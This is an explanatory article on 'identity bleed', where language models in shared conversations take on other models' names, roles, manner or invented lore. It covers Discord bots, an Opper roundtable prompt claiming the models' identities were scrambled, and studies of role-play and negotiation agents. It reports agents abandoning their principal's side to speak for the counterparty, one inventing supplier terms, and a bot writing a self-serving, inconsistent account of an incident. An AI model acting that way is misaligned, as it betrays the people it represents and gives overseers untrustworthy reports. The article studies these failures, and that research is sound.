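# Persona and identity bleed between language models in shared contexts

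## How models share a conversation, and what can pass between them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models further so that the continuation is a reply from a named assistant, like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Most people talk to one assistant at a time, but developers and hobbyists also put several models into one conversation to divide up a job, debate a question, or see what happens. In this kind of conversation, called a shared context, a model's input includes messages that other models wrote.

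A model in a shared context sometimes writes as if it were one of the other participants. This is called identity bleed, and it happens when a model takes a name, role, manner, value or story from another model's messages and presents it as its own. The term does not imply anything about whether models are conscious. It concerns a model's self-concept, which here means only what the model says about who and what it is, and what it does on that basis.

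### How a shared context is put together

A model keeps nothing between replies. For each reply, separate software called the harness collects the messages so far, arranges them into an input, sends it to the model and posts the output. It does this separately for each bot, so a room with three bots has three versions of the conversation.

Each message in a model's input carries a role. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models solve mazes by talking to each other, which required a way to pass messages between 32 models from ten developers. They explain that most current models recognise three roles. A system message (or system prompt) sets the persona, rules and background, a user message holds what a person submits, and an assistant message holds what the model itself generated. There is no role for a second model, so the usual compromise is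 to enter a model's own past messages as assistant text and everyone else's as user text, with the writer's name in front.

In an invented example, three bots named Juniper, Otto and Pike share a channel. Juniper writes, "I keep the log for this channel." Otto writes, "I only check the arithmetic." Pike then asks, "Which of you do I see about yesterday's entry?" The harness now holds three messages and marks them differently for each bot.

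| Message | Juniper's copy | Otto's copy | Pike's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line about keeping the log | assistant | user, labelled "Juniper" | user, labelled "Juniper" |
| The line about arithmetic | user, labelled "Otto" | assistant | user, labelled "Otto" |
| The question about yesterday's entry | user, labelled "Pike" | user, labelled "Pike" | assistant |

When it is Otto's turn, the harness sends the model a system prompt ("You are Otto, a bot that checks sums") followed by the three messages, labeled as in the Otto column. The model predicts what comes next, one word or part of a word at a time. A good prediction here is a message that directs Pike to Juniper. The harness posts the message, and all three copies then contain it.

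Mistakes enter the record in the same way. If Otto had answered "Ask me, I keep the log", Otto would see that sentence on every later turn as something it had said. *GroupMemBench* (2026), a test of how well models remember group chats, formally describes a group as one where every message, including the agent's own, enters the shared history and conditions every later turn.

How the harness presents the conversation depends partly on what each provider's software allows. Juniper's copy opens with an assistant message, which some providers reject, so the harness has to put a filler user message before it. The harness also cannot always use a system message to add a neutral note mid-conversation, such as "that last message came from Juniper". Seven of the 32 models that Davidson and colleagues list, all from Google or Anthropic, did not allow a system message at an arbitrary point in the conversation,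 and three others accepted extra system messages but did not appear to use them.

Davidson and colleagues compare three ways to pass one model's words to another. The simplest is to send them as ordinary user text, as though a person had typed them. But developers have trained models to behave in a particular way towards users, and some become too agreeable. The harness can instead paste the whole dialogue into one user message, as a script for the model to add a line to. This avoids the deference, but it abandons the back-and-forth format that developers optimised the model for. For their own experiments, they chose explicit prefixes. A system prompt tells the model that it is talking to another agent through an intermediary, and a tag at the start of each incoming message shows whether it comes from the agent or the user.

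Some harnesses drop the roles. Anima Labs' *ChapterX*, a framework for running models as bots on the chat service Discord, offers both the role-based format and what it calls prefill mode, where the conversation is a single text. Each line starts with a speaker's name and a colon, and the model continues from its own name. This represents a group more faithfully, since every participant's messages have the same format, but only the names distinguish the model's earlier messages from everyone else's.

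### Where a label fails, "I" is open

In a conversation between one person and one model, the two sides alternate, so the author tag carries no information, as *GroupMemBench* notes. With more participants, the tag matters because the right answer to the same question can depend on who is asking. For example, "my entry" refers to a different entry when Pike says it than when Juniper does.

If the harness leaves out the names in Otto's example, Juniper's and Pike's messages appear to come from a single user, who claims to keep the log and then asks whom to see about it. Otto's own line can still be identified because it has the assistant role. If the harness also flattens the conversation into a single block of text, that role marker is lost too, leaving three first-person sentences with no sign of which one was Otto's. "I'll look it up in my log" would then be a reasonable continuation of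 the text, but it would be wrong coming from Otto, who doesn't keep the log.

Speaker labels can mislead. Two bots that run on the same model may both post under that model's name. A bot that sees a name before every message except its own may start to add one, and if it adds the wrong name, its message will appear to come from someone else. Davidson and colleagues evidently saw this risk, since they told models in the system prompt not to add their own prefixes.

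Models can also confuse identities when the labels are correct. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) measured this problem in an earlier generation of dialogue models in *Am I Me or You?*. They tuned BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook's AI laboratory, on role-played conversations from a fantasy game. The input included the name and description of the model's character and the name of its partner. Human annotators then judged whether each reply fitted the assigned character. The model mistook its identity in about 6.5% of replies, affecting roughly 35% of conversations. In one example, a model playing a guest told a thief that it was the thief and had come to steal. At the point of the mistake, the model gave "thief" a probability of 0.39 and "guest" 0.23.

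This version of BlenderBot read only the last 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its input, so its character description could be cut off. Shuster and colleagues extended the window to 1,024 tokens, enough to hold the whole description, but the errors still appeared in 7.4% of replies and 38% of conversations. The same test flagged 1.3% of lines written by people. The best remedy the researchers tried cut the errors by nearly 65%. The model was far weaker than any in use now, and the training dialogues were between people, so the study is a forerunner of work on identity bleed and not a measurement of it. But it shows that a model can speak as its conversation partner even when its own name is in its input.

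More recent models understand conversations much better, but they still struggle with groups. *GroupChat-Bench* (2024) tested comprehension of long group chats, partly with dialogue from the television series *Friends*, and found that performance fell with more participants and with longer histories. It measured whether models could follow other people's conversations, but did not test whether they could keep track of their own place in one.

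### Three sources of a model's identity

What a model writes after "I am" can come from its training, from the system prompt or from the conversation so far.

A model's default identity is the name and character that developers have trained it to present when nobody assigns it another. A base model, which has had only the first stage of training on large amounts of text, has no settled default and continues in whatever voice the preceding text suggests.

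The system prompt can give a model a persona other than its default. "You are Otto" is usually enough to get a model to answer as Otto, and developers train models to give the system prompt's instructions special weight. The harness also resends the prompt with every request, which keeps the model speaking as one identity as the conversation continues.

The conversation grows with each reply, and it can carry a persona by itself. *Synergistic Simulations* (2024) illustrates this with several agents that run on the same model and differ only in their message histories. In the paper's sample history, the assistant apologises for its quirky accent and then gives the capital of Wisconsin as "Madison, it is, old bean". Whatever first prompted the accent, each reply in that voice adds another example for the model to follow.

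In a group, most of those examples come from other participants. If three bots speak equally often, two thirds of the messages Otto receives are by the other two. A sample configuration for Anima Labs' framework sends the last 400 messages, so Otto would receive a few lines of system prompt followed by 400 messages, about 267 of them from others. Models may give less weight to messages under another name, so the others' influence may be smaller than their share of the text. Which source prevails when they conflict has to be tested, and the result may differ between a name and a tone of voice.

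### What crosses over

The most obvious thing that can pass between models is a name. For example, Otto might sign a message as Juniper, or answer "Juniper" when asked who it is. An observer can check this against the harness's record of which model produced the message.

A model can take on another model's role while keeping its own name. Otto still calls itself Otto but starts keeping the log, which is another model's job, or speaks as though it had always kept the log. In negotiations and other two-sided tasks, this takes the form of echoing, in which an agent abandons its assigned role and speaks from its partner's. We identify these cases by comparing a model's behavior with its assigned role, so they are harder to judge when the instructions are unclear.

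Bleed in manner and stance is harder to identify. Otto's clipped sentences may grow long and nautical like Juniper's, or Otto may start to voice Juniper's opinions about record-keeping as its own. Calling either change bleed requires knowing how Otto writes when Juniper is absent, because models from different developers already share a lot of style, and a long conversation can change a model's writing whoever else is in it.

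The last thing that can pass between models is lore, meaning the names, categories, histories and stories that they invent in conversation and then treat as established. For example, Juniper makes up a flood that destroyed the old log, and a day later Otto claims to remember bailing out the water. To show that this is bleed, someone has to trace the flood to its first mention and find that another model wrote it. It isn't bleed if Otto only reports that Juniper once mentioned a flood.

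Requested impressions and ordinary agreement can look like identity bleed but are not bleed in themselves. If Pike asks Otto to do an impression of Juniper, a good impression is a correct response, though it would suggest bleed if Otto kept it up after the game was over. Otto may also adopt Juniper's view because Juniper gave a good reason, which is a normal part of discussion. This starts to look like bleed when Otto presents the view as one it had always held, or when its tone and self-description change too. The boundary is blurred, so two careful readers could classify the same message differently.

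A wrong name can also come from training. Many texts on the internet show an assistant introducing itself as ChatGPT, and a model trained on enough of them may give that name even when nobody else is in the conversation. To check for this, researchers can ask the same model the same question in an empty conversation. If it gives the wrong name there too, the group did not supply it. An account of bleed that lacks this control can't rule out training as the source of a famous name.

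### Discord servers and the origin of the question

Interest in how models behave together grew out of work with base models. To get a character out of a base model, a user writes the start of a document in which that character speaks and lets the model continue. The document can be a chat log with names and colons, which can hold any number of characters. A pseudonymous researcher called Janus is among the people best known for this kind of prompting. The community wiki's entry, *Janus*, places Janus's first appearance in 2020 on the Discord server of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, and credits Janus with hundreds of hours of interaction with the base model GPT-3. The entry is partly a joke (it calls its subject a "two-faced hyperobject"), so its details may be unreliable. A more sober account from outside the community, Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, refers to Janus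 and other "cyborgists" who have catalogued how AIs act outside the usual helpful-assistant persona.

By 2024 this circle was keeping many models in the same Discord channels as its human members. The fullest first-hand account is *Act I*, a funding appeal on Manifund, a platform for charitable projects. The organiser, who goes by ampdot, had posted it by September of that year. Act I put some 20 to 30 invited people together with bots that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Meta's Llama 405B, among others. Several more bots were fictional or historical characters, most of which ran on the Llama base model. Both people and bots could start conversations, reply at the same time and leave when they liked. The server had already reached Discord's limit of 50 bots. According to ampdot, the Act I community was the same as the Cyborgism community, named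 after a line of alignment research that pairs people with models.

The appeal lists "some agents adopting the personalities of other agents" among its discoveries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often declined requests, and base models picked up this habit from it. Gemini in turn picked up behaviours from the base models. Both would be examples of bleed of manner. The claim about base models is more telling because nobody had trained those models to refuse. But internet text contains many refusals by AI assistants, so a conversation about AI might lead base models to refuse even without Sonnet's example. Exposure also did not always lead to copying. According to Manifund's page, other agents became more resistant to refusals after watching Sonnet's and commenting on them.

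Bots that ran on the same model, especially Claude 3 Opus, also identified with one another as a single collective agent, although they had different names and prompts and nobody had told them they shared a model. This fits the definition less well, because two bots with the same trained character may each recognise their own habits in the other's messages without either having picked up anything from the other.

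All of this comes from one organiser's summary in a funding request. The Manifund page gives no counts and no transcripts showing a personality before and after contact. ampdot ran no unattended loops between models, so a human message may have set off any given change. ampdot expected Act I to produce at least 15 gigabytes of logs a day and hoped to archive them for analysis, but thought the project was most likely to fail by not passing its findings on to other researchers. One commenter found the state of the research hard to follow and asked for proper write-ups. The public mostly saw screenshots on Twitter and the recollections of people who had been there.

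The community has since become somewhat more formal. Janus and Antra Tessera founded Anima Labs in 2025 as a nonprofit institute that studies individual models and "their assemblages", and *A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026) describes it as working alongside a wider group of researchers known as "the borgs". Academic researchers have also taken up the setting. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 set of case studies, put agents with email accounts and their own storage on a private Discord server. The most useful change for studying identity bleed may be that the Anima Labs framework keeps a trace of every request, including the exact text that the model received. When a bot gives the wrong name, an investigator can check whether the label was in that text.

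## A Discord bot that gave another bot's name, and a roundtable asked who was who

The clearest published account of a bot using another bot's name has no such trace behind it. *Two bots, one confused server*, a post by Molina Soler that was online by April 2026, describes an evening on a small Discord server. The server already had a bot called m900, an agent that runs on OpenClaw on a computer in Molina Soler's home. That day Molina Soler added a second bot, Nimbus, which ran on Spacebot.

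Nimbus did not reply when it was first mentioned in the channel at 20:29 UTC. It appeared in the member list but did not reply to four more attempts, while m900 answered every message. At 21:17, 48 minutes after the first attempt, Nimbus greeted Molina Soler in Spanish and offered help without mentioning the delay.

Over the next few minutes, Molina Soler asked the two bots to introduce themselves. m900 did so correctly, but Nimbus introduced itself as "@m900, the Spacebot configured in this server". After some configuration changes, Molina Soler asked again at 21:38 who they both were, and Nimbus again answered that it was m900. When asked at 21:45 why it had not been responding, Nimbus gave a detailed troubleshooting guide that recommended checking Nimbus's configuration in Spacebot, as if Nimbus were a different bot.

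The first introduction attached m900's name to a description, "the Spacebot", that fit Nimbus and not m900, which runs on OpenClaw. If Nimbus got the name from m900's messages, this is identity bleed, limited to a name. The troubleshooting guide is harder to classify. A model whose input never mentions that it is Nimbus would naturally treat the question as a request for help with another program, even without any influence from m900. But m900 had answered messages in the channel during the silence, and if some of those answers suggested fixes, Nimbus may have continued in m900's role as the local helper.

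### The witness was one of the bots

m900 wrote the post. Its last line identifies m900 as the author and as "the one that knew who it was". This was the usual arrangement on the account: in *Building a community hub*, Molina Soler explains that the human defines the projects and m900 writes and publishes. The only witness statement therefore comes from a participant, and one that comes out of the story well. It includes no logs and no prompts, and it does not name the model behind either bot.

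The timeline is specific enough that the events probably happened roughly as described, but the commentary around it is less precise. m900 claims to have answered "who are you?" correctly four times across 45 minutes, but the timeline includes only two such questions, both after the silence had ended.

m900's diagnosis is weaker evidence than its timeline. It wrote that Nimbus had read its messages and "partially merged identities with it in real time", for lack of a strong system prompt. It credited its own steadiness to two identity files that its software reads at the start of every session. This may be right, but nothing in the account suggests that m900 could inspect Nimbus's input. The comparison between the bots is also uneven. They ran on different software and perhaps on different models, and m900 faced no rival claim about who it was, since Nimbus never introduced itself as anyone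 except m900. Controlled experiments that add or remove such anchors can separate these factors, and one evening on Discord cannot.

A fault in the setup would explain much of what happened. Spacebot's Discord setup guide lists several ordinary causes of a silent bot. The bot may lack permission for the channel, or the owner may not have turned on Message Content Intent, a Discord setting the bot needs to read messages after it connects. The guide also says that a configuration entry called a binding connects each server to a particular agent with its own memory, identity and conversation history. If the binding pointed to the wrong agent, or to one with an empty identity, the bot could have been polite but unable to give its own name.

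Nimbus may have taken the name from the server rather than from m900's messages. Molina Soler's earlier post gives the community server's name as m900-hub. If Nimbus joined that server and Spacebot included the server's name in the input, a model with no name of its own could have called itself m900. The second wrong introduction adds little evidence, because Spacebot treats a channel's main messages as one conversation, and Nimbus's first answer was probably in its history by then.

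Nimbus most likely had no usable identity in its prompt and used whatever name was available. That could still count as bleed, depending on where the name came from, but it would be a much weaker result than a model replacing a name it already had.

### Five models that recovered their names

The AI Roundtable is a public website where several models answer the same question. It belongs to Opper, which gives developers access to many models through one connection. Wunderlich explains in *About the AI Roundtable* that in the first round of a debate, each model answers without seeing the others' answers. If they disagree, there is a second round in which every model sees the votes, reasoning and model names from the first and may change its vote.

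One prompt told the models that an infiltrator had compromised their system prompts and randomised their identities "via derangement", a reshuffle in which no model keeps its own identity. The models had to vote first for the model they believed they were, and then for the model they actually were.

The site has two runs of this question, with slightly different panels. The infiltrator in the question was fictional, and neither transcript gives any sign that someone had really swapped the models' prompts. The participants' second-round answers also include their first-round votes.

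| Model | First run: first vote, final vote | Second run: first vote, final vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT, GPT | GPT, GPT |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude, Claude | Claude, Claude |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok, Grok | Grok, Grok |
| Mistral Large | GPT, Mistral | GPT, Mistral |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude, Gemini | Gemini, Gemini |
| Sonar Pro (Perplexity) | no answer | not on the panel |
| Kimi K2.5 | not on the panel | Kimi, GPT |

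In the first run, five of the six models answered, and all five ended by naming their true family. A reviewer model wrote the page's summary, which describes this as each model reclaiming its original identity. But the transcript shows easier ways the models could have reached the right name, so their answers don't establish that their identities were firm enough to survive a direct attack.

Mistral and Gemini both cast wrong first votes before reading anything by another participant, so these errors cannot be bleed. Models also misname themselves in polls where they never see each other. In Opper's *What model are you?*, the coding model Codestral called itself Claude and gave its developer as Mistral AI. Gemini said it had believed the infiltrator story and so looked for a name other than its own. A model's account of its own reasoning does not prove what produced the answer, but this one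 fits the other evidence. In Opper's *Which model are you?*, a poll of eight models with no infiltrator story, Gemini 3.1 Pro named itself correctly, as did the four others that answered. In the second run, however, Gemini voted for itself from the start, so the story did not always have this effect.

By the final vote, the models had labels to rely on, and a model can repeat its own name from the input without having a firm self-concept. Claude supported its vote by quoting its instructions: "You are Claude Opus 4.6." Models sometimes describe prompts they never received, so the quotation needs checking, but the version number makes it credible because Claude models on the same site commonly say they cannot tell which version they are. Claude also cited Gemini's participant label as evidence of Gemini's identity.

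Gemini instead inferred its name from an error message. The sixth participant, Sonar Pro, had failed to answer, and the transcript contained the software's raw error, which named Perplexity as the provider and Sonar Pro as the model. Gemini reasoned that this label was genuine. It concluded that the other labels were probably genuine too, that the derangement was fictional, and that it should vote for the name it had been given. This was a good inference about how Opper's software worked, but it would have led Gemini to vote for Mistral just as confidently if its label had read "Mistral".

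Others argued from style, with mixed results. GPT-5.4 cited its strict compliance with the required answer format, but Opper imposes that format on every model, and Mistral had used the same evidence to conclude that it was GPT. Grok cited its references to its developer, xAI, and to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In a larger poll of 30 models, also listed as Opper's *Which model are you?*, two answers labeled as coming from Claude models make the same references and identify the writer as Grok. Either those references are poor evidence of which model is writing, or the labels are wrong and the site's record of who answered is unreliable.

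In the second run of the infiltrator prompt, Opper replaced Sonar Pro with Kimi K2.5, which began by voting for itself. After reading that GPT-5.4 and Mistral both regarded strict formatting as typical of GPT, Kimi concluded that it was GPT because its own answer was strictly formatted. It also reasoned that the derangement made every model's belief about its own identity false, so the two models that had claimed to be GPT must be wrong and the name was still available.

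Kimi's switch is closer to identity bleed than anything in the first run. Based on other models' descriptions, Kimi gave up a correct name for one it had seen them claim. However, its prompt included a statement that its first belief was false and a request to learn from the others, so it was partly following instructions. Across the two runs, ten of eleven final votes were correct, and the exception shows that a model can vote for the wrong name even when a label is visible.

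### A Claude model "operating under the GPT label"

In a related debate, Opper's models read that a rogue AI might have manipulated their configurations and that one participant, the infiltrator, had received a different question. To show compliance, each model had to vote for itself in the first round. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both claimed to be GPT and voted for GPT, again before seeing any other answers.

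In the second round, Claude had to make sense of a vote for GPT recorded under its own name. It wrote, "I am Claude operating under the GPT label due to configuration issues." It then accused Gemini of being the infiltrator, saying that Gemini had claimed to be GPT and that every other model had identified itself correctly. GPT-5.4 also accused Gemini, which timed out without replying.

The label is again enough to explain why Claude returned to its own name, without assuming another recovery. Claude may not even have written the first answer. In Opper's poll of 20 models, *What specific ai model are you?*, the answer listed under MiniMax M2.7 cites instructions for "a helpful search assistant trained by Perplexity AI". The most natural explanation is that the software sent the question to a different service or put the wrong label on the reply. If the same thing happened in the infiltrator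 debate, a GPT model correctly wrote "I am GPT", the software filed it under Claude, and Claude then invented a reason for having said it. Opper's pages do not include the request records that would show whether this happened.

### Mistral's "self-assessment as Claude"

In the first run of the derangement prompt, Mistral wrote that it changed its vote because it was persuaded by Gemini's observation that "my self-assessment as Claude was likely incorrect". But Mistral had originally voted for GPT, and it was Gemini that had voted for Claude. Mistral gives its original vote as GPT twice in the same answer, and Claude's answer also records it.

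Claude's final answer suggests where the phrase came from. In it, Claude says that Gemini voted for Claude in the first round but acknowledged that, because of the derangement, it probably was not Claude. Gemini had apparently expressed doubt about its own vote. Mistral then repeated that doubt with the word "my", making it a remark about itself.

Read literally, this is a small instance of identity bleed, since Mistral presents part of Gemini's history as its own. But the rest of Mistral's answer doesn't depend on it. Mistral explains why it moved from GPT to Mistral, not from Claude to Mistral, and it rules out Claude because its own reasoning lacked Claude's reflective style.

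In the transcripts, models also make this kind of mistake when their own identity is not involved. In its summary of the second run, the reviewer model stated that Mistral and Kimi had both initially claimed to be GPT, although Kimi had first voted for itself. These models seem to have difficulty keeping track of who wrote what in general, and a slip of wording better explains Mistral's phrase. A third round might have shown whether Mistral would correct the false statement or build on it.

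## Agents that take over the other party's role in debates and negotiations

In the Discord and Roundtable cases, someone noticed a wrong name and then had to work out where it came from. In a controlled experiment, researchers assign each agent an identity in advance, run many conversations and count how often an agent speaks as someone else. This avoids much of the guesswork and, unlike the anecdotes, gives a rate. Two research groups did this in 2024 with models that are weak by current standards, and a team at Salesforce followed in November 2025 with a larger experiment on negotiation. The identities in these experiments are roles set by a system prompt, such as a Spanish citizen or a hotel customer. When an agent slips out of its role, we learn how well the prompt keeps it there, but much less about how firmly the model holds its default identity.

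### Nationalities in a debate

In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) examined whether models could stand in for people from different countries in simulated discussions. They assigned different nationalities to copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and put them in groups of five to discuss questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether the European Union should admit Ukraine in the next ten years.

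Each agent first answered the question in private. The researchers dropped any agent whose answer did not fit the survey results for its country, so the remaining agents at least started out in character. The group then discussed the question, with a chat manager choosing who spoke next. The researchers told some groups to collaborate on an answer and others to debate and defend their positions. Afterwards, each agent answered again in private.

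An agent's private answers can be compared with what it says in the discussion. Baltaji and colleagues call it conformity when an agent voices the group's opinion in the discussion but gives a different one in private both before and after. In confabulation, the agent's final private answer matches neither its original answer nor anything that anyone proposed. In impersonation, an agent with one nationality speaks as if it had another because the discussion mentioned it. Only impersonation is clearly identity bleed, since an Italian agent that goes along with the majority is still speaking as the Italian agent.

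The paper reproduces one case from a debate about admitting Ukraine. The Bulgarian agent had argued for admission and the Italian agent against it. The Spanish agent then began its turn with "As the French agent" and gave five arguments in favour. The closing summary listed the views of the Bulgarian, Italian and French agents but left out the Spanish agent. Anyone who read only the summary would think that the French agent had spoken.

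The researchers counted such cases by searching the transcripts for phrases of the form "As an X agent" with the wrong nationality. These appeared in about one in every 200 messages in collaborations. Impersonation was rarer in debates, where the instructions encouraged agents to stand firm. The paper's discussion gives the debate rate as one in 2,000 interactions, but its results section gives 0.018%, or about one in 5,600. The two figures may count different things, or one may be a mistake. The search would also miss an agent that argued from another country's point of view without saying so.

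Most of these slips came directly after another agent had mentioned a nationality that nobody in the group had. These cases show that an agent can take up an identity that was only mentioned in conversation, without another participant to imitate. They still count as identity bleed because the nationality came from another model's message.

Changes of opinion were much more common than impersonation. When one agent disagreed with the other four, it changed its private answer after the debate 46% of the time, and 88% of those changes were to the group's final answer. These percentages are per agent and the impersonation rates are per message, so they are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that GPT-3.5 changed its opinions far more readily than its nationality.

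### Following a partner's system prompt without having read it

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how chatbots gradually stop following their system prompts. They used self-play, in which two copies of one model talk to each other, each with a different prompt. One copy played the user, and the other was the agent under test.

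The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, which assigned characters, languages, answer formats, facts to remember or ways of answering multiple-choice questions. They paired each prompt with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. In one example, the user copy had to respond with lots of joy and the agent had to reply in French. After eight rounds of conversation, the researchers went back through the transcript. To test the agent at round five, they replaced the user's fifth message with a question about what a tourist should do in London and had the agent answer again. The program then estimated the probability that the new answer was in French. The probe never entered the original conversation, so it could not remind the agent of its instructions.

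Across 200 random pairs of prompts, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds. GPT-3.5-turbo followed its prompt more consistently, but its score still dropped by 10%.

In a side experiment, Li and colleagues asked the agent its partner's probe question and scored the answer with the partner's program. The agent gradually began to follow the partner's instruction too, though it had never seen that instruction, only the messages the other copy wrote while following it. In the example above, the French speaker would have become more joyful. Chatbots are often cheerful anyway, so a single high score would mean little, but a habit the model always had would be present from the first round instead of growing.

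The bleed here is mostly in the agents' manner. Only one of the five prompt categories is about character, and nobody asked the agents who they were.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model was attending less to its system prompt as the conversation went on. When a model produces the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers added up the weights on the system prompt's tokens to get the prompt's share, π. In conversations with a smaller version of the model, LLaMA2-7B, π stayed almost level while the agent was writing a reply, then dropped sharply between replies, when the partner's words entered the input. If the model had spread its attention evenly over the growing text, π would have declined smoothly with every token, whoever wrote it.

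They call this attention decay and claim only that it occurs alongside the drift. To test whether more attention would help, they devised split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the weights on the rest of the conversation to match. If the system prompt has a quarter of the attention and k is 0.5, its share rises to a half. The agent then followed its prompt better but scored somewhat lower on a general-knowledge test. This makes attention decay a plausible cause of the drift. However, they measured success by how well the agent followed its own prompt, so it is still unknown whether the extra attention also stopped the agent from following its partner's.

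A much simpler remedy, repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, performed about as well and better in the later turns. The Salesforce team later tried a version of this and got very different results.

### A customer and a hotel with private goals

Unlike the agents in these two studies, those in *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) had a particular reason to stay in role. In these experiments at Salesforce, one agent acted as the buyer and the other as the seller of hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. The researchers also tested a consultation between a patient and a doctor, who had no competing interests.

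Each agent had a system prompt with its identity, instructions and a private scoring rule. The customer's task was to book a hotel room with a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for one night on a budget of $150. It gained a point for each dollar it saved, lost a point for each dollar over budget, and gained further points for the right bed and amenities. The hotel gained ten points for completing the booking and a tenth of a point for each extra dollar of profit. The agents exchanged only written messages. Each also had software tools that the other could not see, such as the hotel's tool for making a booking and the customer's tool for storing an offer.

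The researchers tested 22 model settings as customers, using models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, some at several levels of reasoning effort. They paired each setting with three sellers, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 66 configurations. They ran each configuration at least ten times and collected over 2,500 conversations. A conversation ended when the agents had finished their business or each had taken at least twelve turns.

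The researchers also varied how firmly the prompt stated the customer's identity. In the version in the paper's appendix, the shortest prompt began "You are a customer agent." A longer one added that the agent was booking a room and should act as someone who needs accommodation. The most explicit one stated that the agent represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's business success.

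These prompts may have contributed to the problem. "Customer agent" can easily be read as "customer service agent", and the instructions that followed included "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", although a guest can't assign rooms. The prompt also promised the customer agent a commission. The longer versions removed the ambiguity in the opening line but kept the rest of the text, so even the most explicit prompt contained instructions that suit a hotel employee. Echoing persisted across all three versions, so a clearer opening line was not enough to prevent it, but this result does not show how often echoing would occur with a prompt that was clear throughout.

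### When the customer welcomes the hotel

In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro played the customer and GPT-5 played the hotel. The hotel offered a king room with breakfast and late checkout for $145, or $140 if the customer confirmed right away. The customer accepted and gave its name as John Smith. The hotel confirmed Mr. Smith's reservation and repeated the details.

Both agents stayed in role until the customer agent, which only had to say thank you, replied to the hotel, "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" It went through the reservation again, wrote "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" and asked whether it could help with anything else. It was addressing the hotel by the customer's own name and speaking for the hotel as "we".

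This is a clear case of identity bleed. The name Business Center Hotel appears in the hotel's system prompt but not in the published customer prompt, so the customer almost certainly got it from the hotel's messages. Most of the customer's reply also closely follows the message just before it.

Other examples involve less copying. In a supply-chain negotiation, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 played a buyer looking for battery cells. After the seller said that its catalogue had no details for them, the buyer took over the seller's role and wrote a sales proposal for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each, with delivery from Shenzhen in 25 days. The buyer seems to have made up these details.

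Echoing does not always cost the agent money. In a car sale, the dealer offered a Toyota for $35,500 and a backup camera for another $500. The customer, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, replied as if it were the dealer, offering to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer called this a great deal and went to get the paperwork, so the customer saved $1,000 by speaking as the dealer. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing makes for worse deals, and it could, but their main evidence is that outcomes varied widely within the same setup. To show that echoing was responsible, they would have to compare the prices that echoing and non-echoing customers paid.

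### How the researchers counted

GPT-4o checked each completed conversation for messages in which either agent spoke from its partner's role. If it found any, it identified the agent and the first such message. A single message was enough, so a customer that acted as the seller once, after the booking, counts the same as one that did so for half the conversation.

Human reviewers judged a sample of cases, roughly half of which GPT-4o had marked positive, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with GPT-4o in 91.1% of cases. They rejected about 13% of its positive verdicts, and GPT-4o missed about 5% of the cases they identified. The reviewers used the same written criteria as the model, so their agreement shows that GPT-4o applied the criteria well, but not whether the criteria are right.

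In a further sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations, while three other judge models found it in 38% to 46%. Shekkizhar and colleagues take this as a sign that their rates may be too low. The human check gives little support to that idea, because the reviewers' verdicts imply a rate close to GPT-4o's. Still, a published rate could have been 50% higher with a different judge.

The researchers judged only conversations that ended in a completed deal, which was about 93% of them. This excludes few conversations, but it could distort the comparison between weaker and stronger models if the weaker ones failed to complete deals more often.

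### Rates by model and setting

Echoing occurred with every developer's models, at rates that ran from about 5% to 70% across models.

| Customer or patient model | Sales negotiations | Medical consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the setting | 15–18% (range for Gemini 2.5 models) |
| GPT-4o | 58% cars, 25% hotels, 17% supplies | none observed |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | none observed |
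| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | none observed |

More capable models were not necessarily better at keeping their roles. Meta's two 2024 Llama models are much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet they echoed far less in the sales negotiations. The differences between developers are too large for model size to explain, which suggests that they come from how each developer trained its models.

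Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply, still echoed the other party, speaking for the wrong side, in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models without reasoning. More reasoning did not reduce the rate, which was 32.7% at low effort, 32.8% at medium and 32.9% at high. In the chains of thought that the researchers could read, models focused on finishing the task and rarely checked whether a reply suited their role.

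Most models had much lower rates in the medical consultations than in the sales negotiations, though Llama 3.1 8B had a higher one. The rates may have been lower because a doctor and a patient differ more clearly than a buyer and a seller. When a patient did echo, it took on the doctor's authority. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing a patient with diabetes, told the doctor that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like" and then interpreted its own test results. It is also harder to judge whether a patient has switched roles, since a well-informed patient might reasonably discuss what a blood sugar reading means.

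Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that it becomes more likely as a conversation gets longer and mention attention decay as a possible reason. The stage of the negotiation may also explain the timing. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so by turn 7.6 the two sides are usually agreeing on terms and confirming the deal. The hotel customer slipped right after the hotel's confirmation message, which is easy to imitate. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 also tended to echo early, around turns 3 and 4, in the few conversations where they echoed. In this experiment, later turns were also later stages of the negotiation. To separate the two effects, researchers could have the agents talk about something else for a while before they begin to bargain.

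### The partner's role or the assistant's

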